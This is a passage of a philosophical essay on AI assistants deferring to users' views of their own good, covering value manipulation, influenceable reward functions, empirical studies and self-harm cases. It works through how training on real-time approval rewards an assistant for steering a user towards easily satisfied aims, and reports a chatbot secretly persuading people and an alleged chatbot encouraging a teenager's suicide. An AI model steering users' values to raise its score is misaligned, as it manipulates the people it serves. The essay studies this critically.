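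If Marta's indifference to friendship fails Christman's test, the assistant loses a reason to go by what she says now, but that doesn't show that friends are good for her. A lifelong recluse could say the same words and pass, so the assistant can't apply the test by looking at the indifference alone. It can ask Marta how she came to see friendship this way, and whether she would want to know if the story about the laughter were false. Before asking, it should consider whether her partner reads her messages. Meanwhile, it can write the refusal she asked for in a way that leaves her friend willing to invite her again.

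### Every value has outside causes

One might object that Ines's love of achievement also had outside causes. A teacher played her an opera when she was fifteen, and her parents applauded her first songs. If outside causes disqualified a value, no user would have a conception of their good to defer to. The developer's theory of wellbeing would also be disqualified, because parents and teachers influenced the people who wrote it.

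The objection defeats any test that requires values to have no causes, but Christman's test doesn't require that. The relevant difference between Ines and Marta is how the influence on each of them worked. Ines's teacher showed her something she could examine and could have disliked, and his lessons would have worked just as well if she had known what he was trying to do. Marta's partner relied on a false story and punished her for checking it. Many cases fall in between, such as advertising, or parents who praise a child only for winning.

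A harder version of the objection is that people's past also shapes the standards they use to judge it. If Marta's partner has taught her that jealousy proves love, she may look back on his sulking with approval. Nobody can suspend all their standards at once, but people can examine one value in light of others, and they can hear from someone outside the influence. Marta's isolation is therefore a reason to distrust how she acquired her view, whether or not friendship is good for her, because it removed the people most likely to have told her that the story was false.

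### How deference can reward steering

Suppose a developer scores its assistant by how well it serves whatever conception of their good the user holds at the time. The opera is difficult, so the assistant can serve Ines's present aims only well enough to score 4 out of 10. It could instead persuade her over several weeks that ambition was a mistake and that she wants only rest. Because rest is easy to arrange, she would then give its help a 9, although the outcome deserves a 2 by her earlier conception.

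Her two years contain eight quarters. If the assistant keeps helping with the opera, it scores 4 points a quarter, or 32 in all. If it spends the first quarter persuading her, it scores nothing for that quarter and 9 for each of the other seven, or 63 in all. By her earlier conception, the two years in which it persuades her are worth only 14. Persuading her gives the assistant a higher total from the second quarter onwards, when it has 9 points instead of 8. Nobody has to program the assistant to manipulate her, because training that rewards the higher total will favour whatever behaviour produces it.

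Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. Standard models in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, assume one fixed reward function. Their model adds a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the situation is *s* and the assistant takes action *a*, the function

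*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

gives the probability that the situation becomes *s*′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) depends on θ, so the same step can be good by one conception and bad by another. An assistant influences a person if the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on differ from what they would have been had it done nothing.

Scoring each step by the conception the person holds at that step means maximising

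Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁; θₜ).

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use something close to it. In their example, a user initially scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but scores it at +100 once the exposure has made him a believer. A system that looks more than two steps ahead will always convert him. They also prove a general result for simple cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that looks far enough ahead will influence the person if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than the best available without the influence.

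Training the system to optimise only for the short term doesn't reliably solve this. An assistant trained to maximise a single quarter's score would leave Ines's ambitions alone, but some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but loses the user's trust later. In that case, optimising for the longer term is safer.

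### Judging by earlier, later or both sets of values

The developer could score the outcomes using a different conception of the user's good. The table adds two assumptions to Ines's case, about how she would fare without the assistant and how she would rate each outcome if she loved rest.

| Outcome | Her earlier conception | Her conception after steering |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3 | 2 |
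| Help with the opera | 4 | 1 |
| Persuasion, then rest | 2 | 9 |

If we judge by her final conception, steering scores 9 and honest help scores 4, because without steering she keeps her earlier view to the end. People often judge better in retrospect, but this rule ignores anything they thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

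Honest help wins by 4 to 2 under the earlier conception. This is the right answer for Ines, but the rule of using the earlier conception has problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that went only by his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him there. The rule also protects whatever conception the user already held when the assistant first met them. If the assistant first met Marta last month, her earliest recorded conception is the one her partner gave her.

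If we average both conceptions equally, steering scores 5.5. Honest help scores 4 if we count only the conceptions Ines comes to hold, and 2.5 if we also count the one that steering would have produced. For honest help to win, the earlier conception needs a weight above about 0.71 on the first way of counting, or above 0.8 on the second. Averaging favours steering because the assistant can choose a conception that is easy to satisfy. Sen made the same complaint about satisfaction as a measure, since hardship can raise people's scores by lowering what they ask for.

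Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious, ParetoUD, allows the assistant to do something only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every conception the person could reach. It then excludes any option that another permitted option beats. Steering fails because it scores 2 under Ines's earlier conception, while having no assistant scores 3. Helping with the opera also fails, because it scores 1 under the rest-loving conception, while having no assistant scores 2. So the assistant has to do nothing, even though Ines will never hold the rest-loving conception unless the assistant persuades her to. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they consider either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

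Later work has mostly warned against relying on old preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models populations whose values change, and finds that anchoring a system more strongly to historical preferences lowers utility across its experiments. It suggests updating the system's model of its users faster, and cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of past, present and future selves. Faster updating helps when people change for their own reasons, but it would also let an assistant that steered Ines be rewarded for it sooner. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models still don't represent goals that change over months. A developer using them might not notice that Ines's aims had changed, and would be even less likely to learn why.

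### What the evidence says about current assistants

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models support their users' agency. For each of six kinds of behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from simulated users. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies by deducting points from ten.

In the test of value manipulation, simulated users stated very unusual values, such as caring about palindromic numbers, and faced a choice between these and something conventional like money. Models scored well if they accepted the user's value and helped accordingly. The average score was 41.6 per cent, with Meta's models highest at 56.2 per cent and Anthropic's lowest at 23.3 per cent. Because the users were simulated, the test measures how often models argue for conventional goods, but not whether real users would be persuaded. Some of the stated values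 may also be preferences rather than welfare values.

In another test, users asked a model to make an important decision for them, said they would act on its answer, and gave a reason such as stress. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 38.7 per cent, with Anthropic's models at 60.7 and OpenAI's at 21.2. Typically, a model expressed hesitation and then made a recommendation anyway. A recommendation can still defer to the user, though. If Ines asked whether to resign, a model that based its recommendation on her own view of her good would respect her standard but still lose marks.

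To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people's scores agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The marking is therefore reasonable by human standards, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency. None of the models is from 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

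Real conversations give a better idea of how often users hand over their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened and classified the conversations so that no researcher read them. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users delegate moral and normative judgements to the assistant. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, illustrates the danger with someone deciding whether to quit a job who begins to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they really value.

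Severe cases of this potential occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild ones in about 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample in which a user's value judgements had become visibly distorted. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Marta would not appear in such data, because she thinks her partner is right.

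Users mostly asked for these judgements, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and rarely pushed back on the answers. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had made an inauthentic value judgement or taken an action they regretted. So a developer that trains on immediate approval may reward the conversations most likely to displace a user's values. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Selecting replies by the model's scores did not reduce the rate of disempowering replies or substantially increase it.

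Experiments can show whether an assistant changes a user's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about three real dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, participants either talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had instructed the models to support people's thinking without recommending anything or advocating any value. Compared with readers of the fixed text, people who talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards values concerned with their own interests, such as personal success, and away from those concerned with others. This small to medium effect had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which involved no AI.

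Chatbots that try to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral acts were from 1 to 9. A chatbot with secret instructions then argued for stricter ratings where a person had been lenient and more lenient ones where they had been strict. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings didn't change after conversations with a neutral chatbot, though participants found the two chatbots equally convincing. Because the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be extreme ratings drifting back to normal, though Teng and colleagues report analyses that exclude this. Only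 26 people contributed to the result for strictness.

Neither experiment asked people what makes their own lives go well. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to Marta's situation. In two of its experiments, sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human to share them with next. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last. But an assistant that gained users this way would benefit from Marta not needing friends, just as her partner does.

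An assistant that learns a user's values in order to defer to them may also become better at steering that user. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave 336 people the same facts about defence spending, framed in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. Arguments that matched a person's values persuaded them, while mismatched ones tended to push them the other way. An assistant that knows how much Ines values achievement could therefore recommend rest by telling her that great composers owed their success to it.

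### What developers and assistants can do

The assistant could tell Ines when it has influenced her. Christman's test almost requires this, because she can't accept or reject how she acquired a value if she doesn't know how she acquired it. Telling her won't be enough to protect her, though. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a biased writing assistant changed people's attitudes even after a warning, and other work in which people were still persuaded after disclosure. A specific record would be more useful than a general warning. It could show Ines that she ranked the opera first in January, that the assistant brought up rest eleven times in February, and that she changed her ranking in March.

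Widening a user's options addresses adaptation more directly. An assistant can look for a grant, a training place or a cheaper room, then see whether the user's wants change once these are available. It might tell Marta about a choir that meets while her partner is at work, if it would be safe for her to go. But the assistant still has to choose which options to show, and that choice may influence the user. Participants in Rahman's experiment moved in a common direction even though the models recommended nothing, so it helps if some options come from other people.

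Delaying irreversible steps helps when the influence on a user will fade. If a ten-minute conversation makes Ines care more about her own advancement for an hour, the harm comes from what she signs in that hour. The assistant can draft her resignation in the evening and suggest sending it the next day. But it can't suggest waiting for every consequential task. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford laboratory, studying conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, found that over half involved such tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Delay also doesn't always help. Waiting two weeks wouldn't have removed the effects that Teng and colleagues found, and if Marta decides one morning to leave her partner, urging her to wait could put her in danger.

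The most direct remedy for steering is for the developer to score the assistant by the conception Ines would have had without its influence, so that changes it caused don't count as successes. If that is her earlier conception, persuading her to rest earns 2 instead of 9, and helping with the opera earns 4. This resembles what Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, which uses the conceptions people would have held if the assistant had done nothing. Unlike anchoring to the past, this remedy lets Ines change for her own reasons.

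This remedy applies to how the developer scores the assistant, and it needn't affect what the assistant does for Ines today. If she has come to want rest, however that happened, the assistant can tell her what it knows about the cause and then help her rest, but it shouldn't earn a 9 for having changed her mind. Without this separation, the assistant would have to refuse what Ines wants now because of what she used to want.

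A developer can't observe what a particular user would have wanted without such influence, but it can randomly vary how its assistant talks about work and rest, then compare what large groups of users say they value some months later. If users of one version drift towards easily satisfied aims, the developer has found that the version steers people, even though it can't tell which users it affected. The experiment would require consent, and asking people about their values can itself change those values.

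The rule would also deny the assistant credit for changes that people are glad of. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is the whole point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It seems safe enough to make one exception and count changes that the user asked for in advance. Ines has said she wants to stop measuring herself against her rival. If the assistant helps her do that, the result is as good by her earlier conception as by her later one.

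## When the user's conception is self-destructive

A user's view of her own good can be coherent, stable and free of manipulation, and still put her in danger. Whether an assistant that defers to her view would have to help her harm herself depends on what she thinks, and people who make similar requests can think very different things.

Ruth was driving when her brother died in a crash. She has hated herself since, and wants her life to go badly. Simeon thinks that suffering is good for him. Kaja climbs high mountains in winter, and Esther, a Jehovah's Witness, would refuse a blood transfusion even to save her life. Both accept a grave risk for an ideal. Lena has anorexia nervosa and says that being thin matters more to her than anything else.

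### Wanting to fare badly

Ruth asks the assistant to help her turn down a promotion because she thinks she doesn't deserve it. Deferring to her conception of her own good doesn't support this plan, because she believes the promotion would be very good for her and wants to refuse it for that reason. Her reason is moral, like the dissident's reason for risking prison.

The assistant still can't accept the job in her name, because the decision is hers. But writing the refusal wouldn't benefit her by anyone's standard, including her own. So the assistant has good reason to ask first whether she would want a friend in her position to refuse, and whether she has talked to anyone about the crash.

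Simeon's case is different, because he thinks his unheated room and months of silence make his life better. Many ascetics value hardship for the discipline or closeness to God they expect it to bring. If Simeon does too, the assistant can suggest ways to get these that won't damage his lungs. If he thinks suffering is good in itself, deference does support helping him, and any limit on that help needs a different justification, such as doubts about whether his choice is voluntary. The assistant should also check what he means, because people who say that pain is good for them sometimes mean that they deserve it. If Simeon means that, his case is like Ruth's.

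### Bradley's paradox

Ruth's wish also causes trouble for some theories of wellbeing. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2006) imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. He has a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of strength 10 for his life to go badly. On a Summative desire theory, how well his life goes depends only on these two desires.

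If his desire for a bad life is satisfied, his total is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire isn't satisfied. If the desire is frustrated, his total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly, as he wanted, and the desire is satisfied.

The contradiction arises only when the rest of a life is close to the line between good and bad. If missing the apple had counted for −20, Epimenides would have a negative total either way, and his desire for a bad life would be satisfied. But a theory of wellbeing shouldn't produce contradictions even in rare cases.

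As Bradley shows, the paradox affects many theories that make wellbeing depend on whether the world matches a person's attitudes. If true beliefs are good for people, for example, the truth of someone's belief that his life is going badly can improve his life just enough to make the belief false. Simple hedonism avoids the paradox because the value of a pleasure doesn't depend on whether anything else is true, which is also why it has trouble with the experience machine.

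A desire theorist might refuse to count desires that aren't worth having. Bradley replies with the example of Jeff, who has done terrible things and wants to fare badly out of a sense of justice. We might well admire that desire. The theorist could instead ignore desires about one's own desires, but then a smoker who wants to lose her craving for cigarettes would not benefit from the satisfaction of that desire itself.

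Heathwood argues that the puzzle about wanting to be badly off is a puzzle about desire in general. Someone could want, with a strength of 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction, and the same contradiction would arise whatever wellbeing is. A solution to the general puzzle would therefore also solve the one about wellbeing. Bradley agrees that the puzzle is wider but denies that this rescues every theory, since a hedonist who gives extra value to pleasure in things that are true faces a separate paradox. Skow instead revises desire theory so that a person's welfare depends partly on how close their desires come to being satisfied. Wanting to be badly off then no longer implies a contradiction.

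Theories based on what people judge to be good for them can avoid the paradox more easily. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, explains that Epimenides would have to judge it good for him that his life goes badly for him. That judgement is incoherent, so a theory that counts only coherent judgements can ignore it. Deference also relies on people's judgements about their own good, so Ruth's wish for her life to go badly doesn't become part of the standard.

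Davies then describes a paradox that these theories don't escape. Pythagoras dislikes the number ten. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him have come true, and his last is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten came true. If the last judgement comes true, that makes ten, so it doesn't come true. If it doesn't, there are only nine, so it does. Davies argues that requiring coherence doesn't help, because Pythagoras's judgements are coherent and he has been unlucky, like a customer who values two cakes but can afford only one.

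This is a problem for anyone who has to say how well Pythagoras's life went. An assistant can help him find a house with a number below ten without knowing how well his life is going overall.

### Risking death for an ideal

Deference applies fully to Kaja. She doesn't want to die, and she thinks a life without mountains would be poor for her. The assistant can help her study the forecast and set a time to turn back. Both serve her own standard, since she hopes to climb for another thirty years. The assistant should also tell her if she has underestimated the avalanche risk. Ines's opera is a milder case.

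Esther's case is harder because her refusal could make her death certain. Haybron and Tiberius hold that forcing treatment on people who refuse it for religious reasons can't be justified as a benefit to them. A hospital might have other grounds for treating Esther, such as the needs of her young children, but it would have to defend those grounds openly instead of claiming to act for her good.

One could object that deference covers a person's ends but not her factual beliefs, and that "a transfusion would separate me from God" looks like a factual belief. Suppose a man refuses a transfusion because he thinks all donated blood carries a fatal infection. A doctor who corrects him helps him by his own standard. If Esther's belief is also false, and she refuses only to be with God, then the transfusion would save her life without taking away anything she could really have had.

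But Esther may value obedience to God for its own sake, in which case forced treatment would defeat one of her ends even if God doesn't exist. A doctor can also show the other patient a laboratory report, but has nothing comparable to show Esther. And many people are religious even when they are moderately informed and reflective, which is all that Haybron and Tiberius's test of consent requires. So their verdict survives the objection, although the transfusion might benefit Esther by her own standard if she cares only about the reward. Even then, nobody is in a position to claim that it would.

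The verdict also holds only if the refusal is really hers. If members of her congregation are sitting round the bed, the doctor should ask to speak to her alone.

### How voluntary a dangerous choice must be

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Ignorance, pressure, alcohol, strong emotion, illness and immaturity can all make a choice less voluntary. The more dangerous and irreversible an act is, the more voluntary it has to be before others are obliged not to interfere. A man who has had four glasses of wine can decide to order dessert, but his friends may stop him from swimming out to sea. When someone seems about to do himself terrible harm for no apparent reason, Feinberg lets others delay him while they find out whether his choice is voluntary enough. Because this is soft paternalism, they must stop interfering if it is.

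A sliding standard is open to abuse. Anyone who dislikes Kaja's climbing can keep demanding more proof that she has thought about it, and the danger will always seem to justify the demand. Her years of training and careful plans should be enough proof.

Doctors and courts usually need a yes-or-no answer, so they ask whether a person has decision-making capacity. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged sixteen or over have it. Under the Act, someone lacks capacity for a particular decision if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision is not enough to prove incapacity. Without that rule, a doctor could treat Esther's refusal as evidence that she lacks capacity, and override it on that basis.

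If someone does lack capacity, the Act requires others to decide in the person's "best interests". They must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but they don't have to follow them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention called for replacing the best-interests standard for adults with the best interpretation of their will and preferences. The committee also rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

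Deference supports the committee's view of the standard. If a man with advanced dementia has always hated crowds, a helper who defers to the man's conception of his good won't send him to a busy day centre just because company is on an objective list of goods. But a best-interests decision could give his values the same weight, so the two approaches may agree about him. They diverge when a person's will conflicts with their earlier or deeper preferences. If Lena refuses all treatment today but spent years hoping to become a vet, her will and preferences don't determine whether the refusal or the hope should prevail.

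Haybron and Tiberius think that the deference we owe people grows with their capacity for self-government. This is plausible for children. A parent should let a six-year-old choose her own socks, and a fifteen-year-old choose her own subjects at school. It is less plausible for adults, because without a limit it would give a philosopher with great self-control more authority over her own life than a disorganised plumber has over his. It seems better to say that deference increases with this capacity only up to some threshold, and that all competent adults above it have the same authority.

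The principle also fails to distinguish whether a person has the authority to make his own decisions from whether his conception of his good should guide them. The man with dementia may be unable to manage his money but still have clear views about what makes a day good. Someone else then has to make financial decisions for him, but should still be guided by his conception of his good.

### When an illness changes what someone values

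Lena's illness threatens the standard we would defer to, her own conception of her good. In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and gave the patients a standard test of competence to decide about treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) report in *Appreciating anorexia* that the patients generally understood the illness and its possible consequences, and typically had no difficulty reasoning about treatment. But their values had changed. One said of her weight and body size that "it's the most important thing in my life", and much more important than relationships. Tan and colleagues suggest that the illness may compromise competence in ways that the usual legal tests miss.

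The finding came from only ten patients, but *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports later interviews with 29 young women that supported it. Many of the women thought anorexia could make people less able to decide about treatment, partly because it changed their values and came to feel like part of who they were. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) adds that anxiety can drive a patient's decision even when she sincerely gives other reasons for it, and that inner conflict can make her preferences and beliefs unstable.

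A person with anorexia may still be able to decide for themselves. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women with the illness, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Experts disagree about this. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders and found that 23 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States thought such patients lacked the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Those who thought so put more emphasis on the patients' values than the others did.

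Judging whether a patient is competent to refuse treatment can become circular. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent of the psychiatrists surveyed agreed that refusals of treatment come from the illness and don't fully reflect the patient's true wishes. If a doctor starts from that assumption, nothing Lena says can count as a competent refusal. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that some assessments infer incapacity from the presence of anorexia and disregard the patient's own reasoning.

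Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, try to avoid this by asking whether patients can use their values, rather than whether those values are good. Patients must possess values, have access to them, reason with them about what to do, and be able to act on the result. Someone with severe depression may not care what happens to her, and someone terrified of needles may want treatment but be unable to keep that in mind when the syringe appears. On their account, a person lacks capacity in this way only if the impairment is substantial and comes from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. This protects people whose values are merely unusual.

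They contrast their view with Jennifer Hawkins's. She would let assessors find incapacity when there is good evidence that the patient is making a serious mistake about her own good and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This would settle Lena's case quickly, but it requires a standard for what counts as a mistake about one's own good. Refusing to gain weight is obviously a mistake according to an objective list, though not by Lena's present standard, and an assessor who uses the list has assumed a theory of wellbeing.

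Testing for the ability to value has the opposite weakness. Lena has a value, keeps it constantly in mind, reasons from it well and acts on it with great determination, so she seems to pass unless the illness also blocks her access to the other things she cares about. There is often evidence that it does. If she talks about veterinary school on good days but can't think about it after a meal, her fear is blocking her access to a value she still has.

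Lena may also be wrong about how thin she is. Gadsby, in *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs*, distinguishes valuing thinness from believing that one isn't thin. He cites research in which many patients were already thinner than the body they had chosen as their ideal. He thinks misleading experiences sustain the false belief, because patients misjudge their size when they compare themselves with others or estimate whether they can fit through a gap. So an assistant that fully accepted Lena's ideal could still tell her that she is already thinner than it. This might not help much. Gadsby notes that what doctors, family and friends tell patients has little effect, and some patients' ideals are themselves dangerous.

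Patients' later views are some guide to which values to trust. All 29 women interviewed for the 2010 study thought compulsory treatment was justified when necessary to save someone's life. Many had resisted compulsory treatment and were later grateful for it. The women were much less willing to support compulsion to treat the disorder when the patient's life wasn't at risk.

Gratitude afterwards can mislead, as it would if an assistant persuaded Ines to want only rest and she then thanked it. But Lena's case is different if recovery restores her earlier values, because she would then support the treatment both as the person she was before the illness and as the person she is after it. Someone who fell ill at twelve may have no earlier adult values to return to. The study also recruited participants through treatment centres, so it is unlikely to represent people who have avoided treatment,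 and it couldn't include anyone who had died.

Even a finding of incapacity doesn't always lead to forced treatment. Watkins discusses *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB*, a 2020 case about a woman with anorexia whom the judge called intelligent and articulate. The court found that she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia treatment, but that tube feeding her against her wishes was not in her best interests.

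### Instructions given in advance

People whose illness comes and goes can say beforehand which of their views others should follow. A self-binding directive tells doctors to override the person's refusal of treatment during a future episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought such directives were definitely or probably a good idea, and 90 (10 per cent) thought they were not.

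The researchers then looked at the reasons 565 of these people gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89 per cent said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Of the 65 opponents, many had practical worries about writing or applying a directive, 40 per cent said their thinking during an episode could be valid, and 40 per cent raised objections of principle, such as the loss of rights. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (36 per cent against 25 per cent), so ignorance of compulsion doesn't seem to explain their support.

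The response rate was only 5.61 per cent, and the respondents were mostly well-educated white British women. The question also began with the claim that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. The survey therefore can't show what proportion of people with bipolar disorder want these directives, but it does show that hundreds do. This is a problem for the UN committee, because abolishing involuntary treatment out of respect for people's will would frustrate the considered will of those who asked for it.

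Still, the opponents' objection is serious. Someone who is cheerful, sleepless and spending freely may be starting an episode or just having a good month. Directives work best if doctors act early, when the person may still have capacity and is entitled to change her mind. Few people with bipolar disorder have made even an ordinary advance plan. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* reviews two surveys in which around 11 and 17 per cent had made a formal statement requesting treatment.

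While she is well, a user could give an assistant a milder instruction of this kind, such as to tell her if she starts sending business plans at four in the morning and to offer to message her sister. If she later objects, the assistant can't test her capacity. It can remind her of what she wrote and suggest that she sleep before she spends anything, but it shouldn't lock her out of her accounts unless she has clearly authorised more.

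### What the developers have said

Doctors who assess capacity can meet the patient, read her records and talk to her family, but an assistant usually sees only text. A fourteen-year-old can write like an adult. A novelist, a nurse and a person in despair can ask the same question about suicide, and someone with anorexia can describe herself as an athlete in training.

These situations are a small share of conversations but involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

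The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. They also told it to help users feel heard, without diagnosing them or hurrying out of the conversation, and to suggest immediate help if they might be in imminent danger. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business deploying it. Users may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk.

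Models don't always follow such rules, particularly in long conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of test conversations with several turns. OpenAI has also said its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility, and seven more lawsuits against it followed that November. In Florida, a mother had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury would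 decide in that case what a chatbot company owes a user in danger.

The allegations in the California case don't describe deference. The user was a sixteen-year-old in crisis, not a competent adult with a settled view of his good, and despair isn't a conception of one's good. None of the reasons for deferring to Ines support going along with him.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant that suspects a user is in danger can decline a request, tell the user candidly what worries it, direct them to human help, or alert someone else. Each of these can be a mistake in two ways.

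| Response | Cost if the user was not in danger | Cost of leaving it out if they were |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to help | A capable adult loses help and may stop confiding | The assistant contributes to the harm |
| Speaking candidly | Brief annoyance, or a feeling of being judged | The user never hears a fact or doubt that might have mattered |
| Directing to human help | A few seconds, or a sense of dismissal if it happens repeatedly | The user stays alone with a program |
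| Alerting others | Lost privacy, and perhaps a police visit or contact with an abuser | The user may die |

How confident the assistant needs to be that the user is in danger depends on how much harm and good a response could do. If a response does *H* units of harm when it is needless and *B* units of good when it is needed, it is worth making when the probability of danger is above *H*/(*H* + *B*). Suppose that giving a crisis line's number does 1 unit of harm if needless and 50 units of good if needed. The assistant should then give it whenever the probability is above about 2 per cent. If sending the police does 50 units of harm if needless and 100 units of good if needed, the threshold is one in three.

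Because danger is rare, the probability that a flagged user is in danger will often fall between those thresholds, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users are in danger, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag about 1,425 people who are in danger and 9,985 who aren't, so about one in eight of the people it flags will be in danger. That is easily enough to justify offering a phone number but not enough to justify sending the police. *H* and *B* are guesses, but false alarms would outnumber correct ones with any similar figures.

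OpenAI's policies in 2025 roughly fitted this reasoning. In August, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, it introduced controls that could notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Alerting a parent is easier to justify, because a teenager has less authority over the decision and a parent can respond more gently than the police. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. For adults, much of the objection to alerting a trusted contact goes away if the user chose that person in advance.

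Declining to help needs more care than developers might expect, because an assistant can decline one request and continue the conversation. If Lena asks for a diet that would endanger her, the assistant should refuse even if it isn't sure she is ill. Wrongly refusing a healthy athlete would cause some inconvenience, but a sports dietitian could advise her in person. The assistant can still talk to Lena about her day and about becoming a vet. If Esther asks for help writing down her refusal of blood products, the assistant should explain what the refusal could mean medically and suggest that she discuss it privately with her doctor. It should then help her write it, because declining would replace her view of her own good with the developer's.

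Ines could need this kind of help too. Late one night in the second winter, she writes that the strings are still wrong and she doesn't much care whether she wakes up tomorrow. She might only be exhausted. The assistant should ask her plainly whether she is thinking about killing herself, give her the number of a crisis line, and offer to help her contact her brother. If she says she is just tired, it can believe her, stay alert to anything similar, and go back to the strings in the morning. It shouldn't treat the remark as proof that she ought to have moved home. If she says yes, the assistant should set the score aside and do what it can to get her talking to another person that night.
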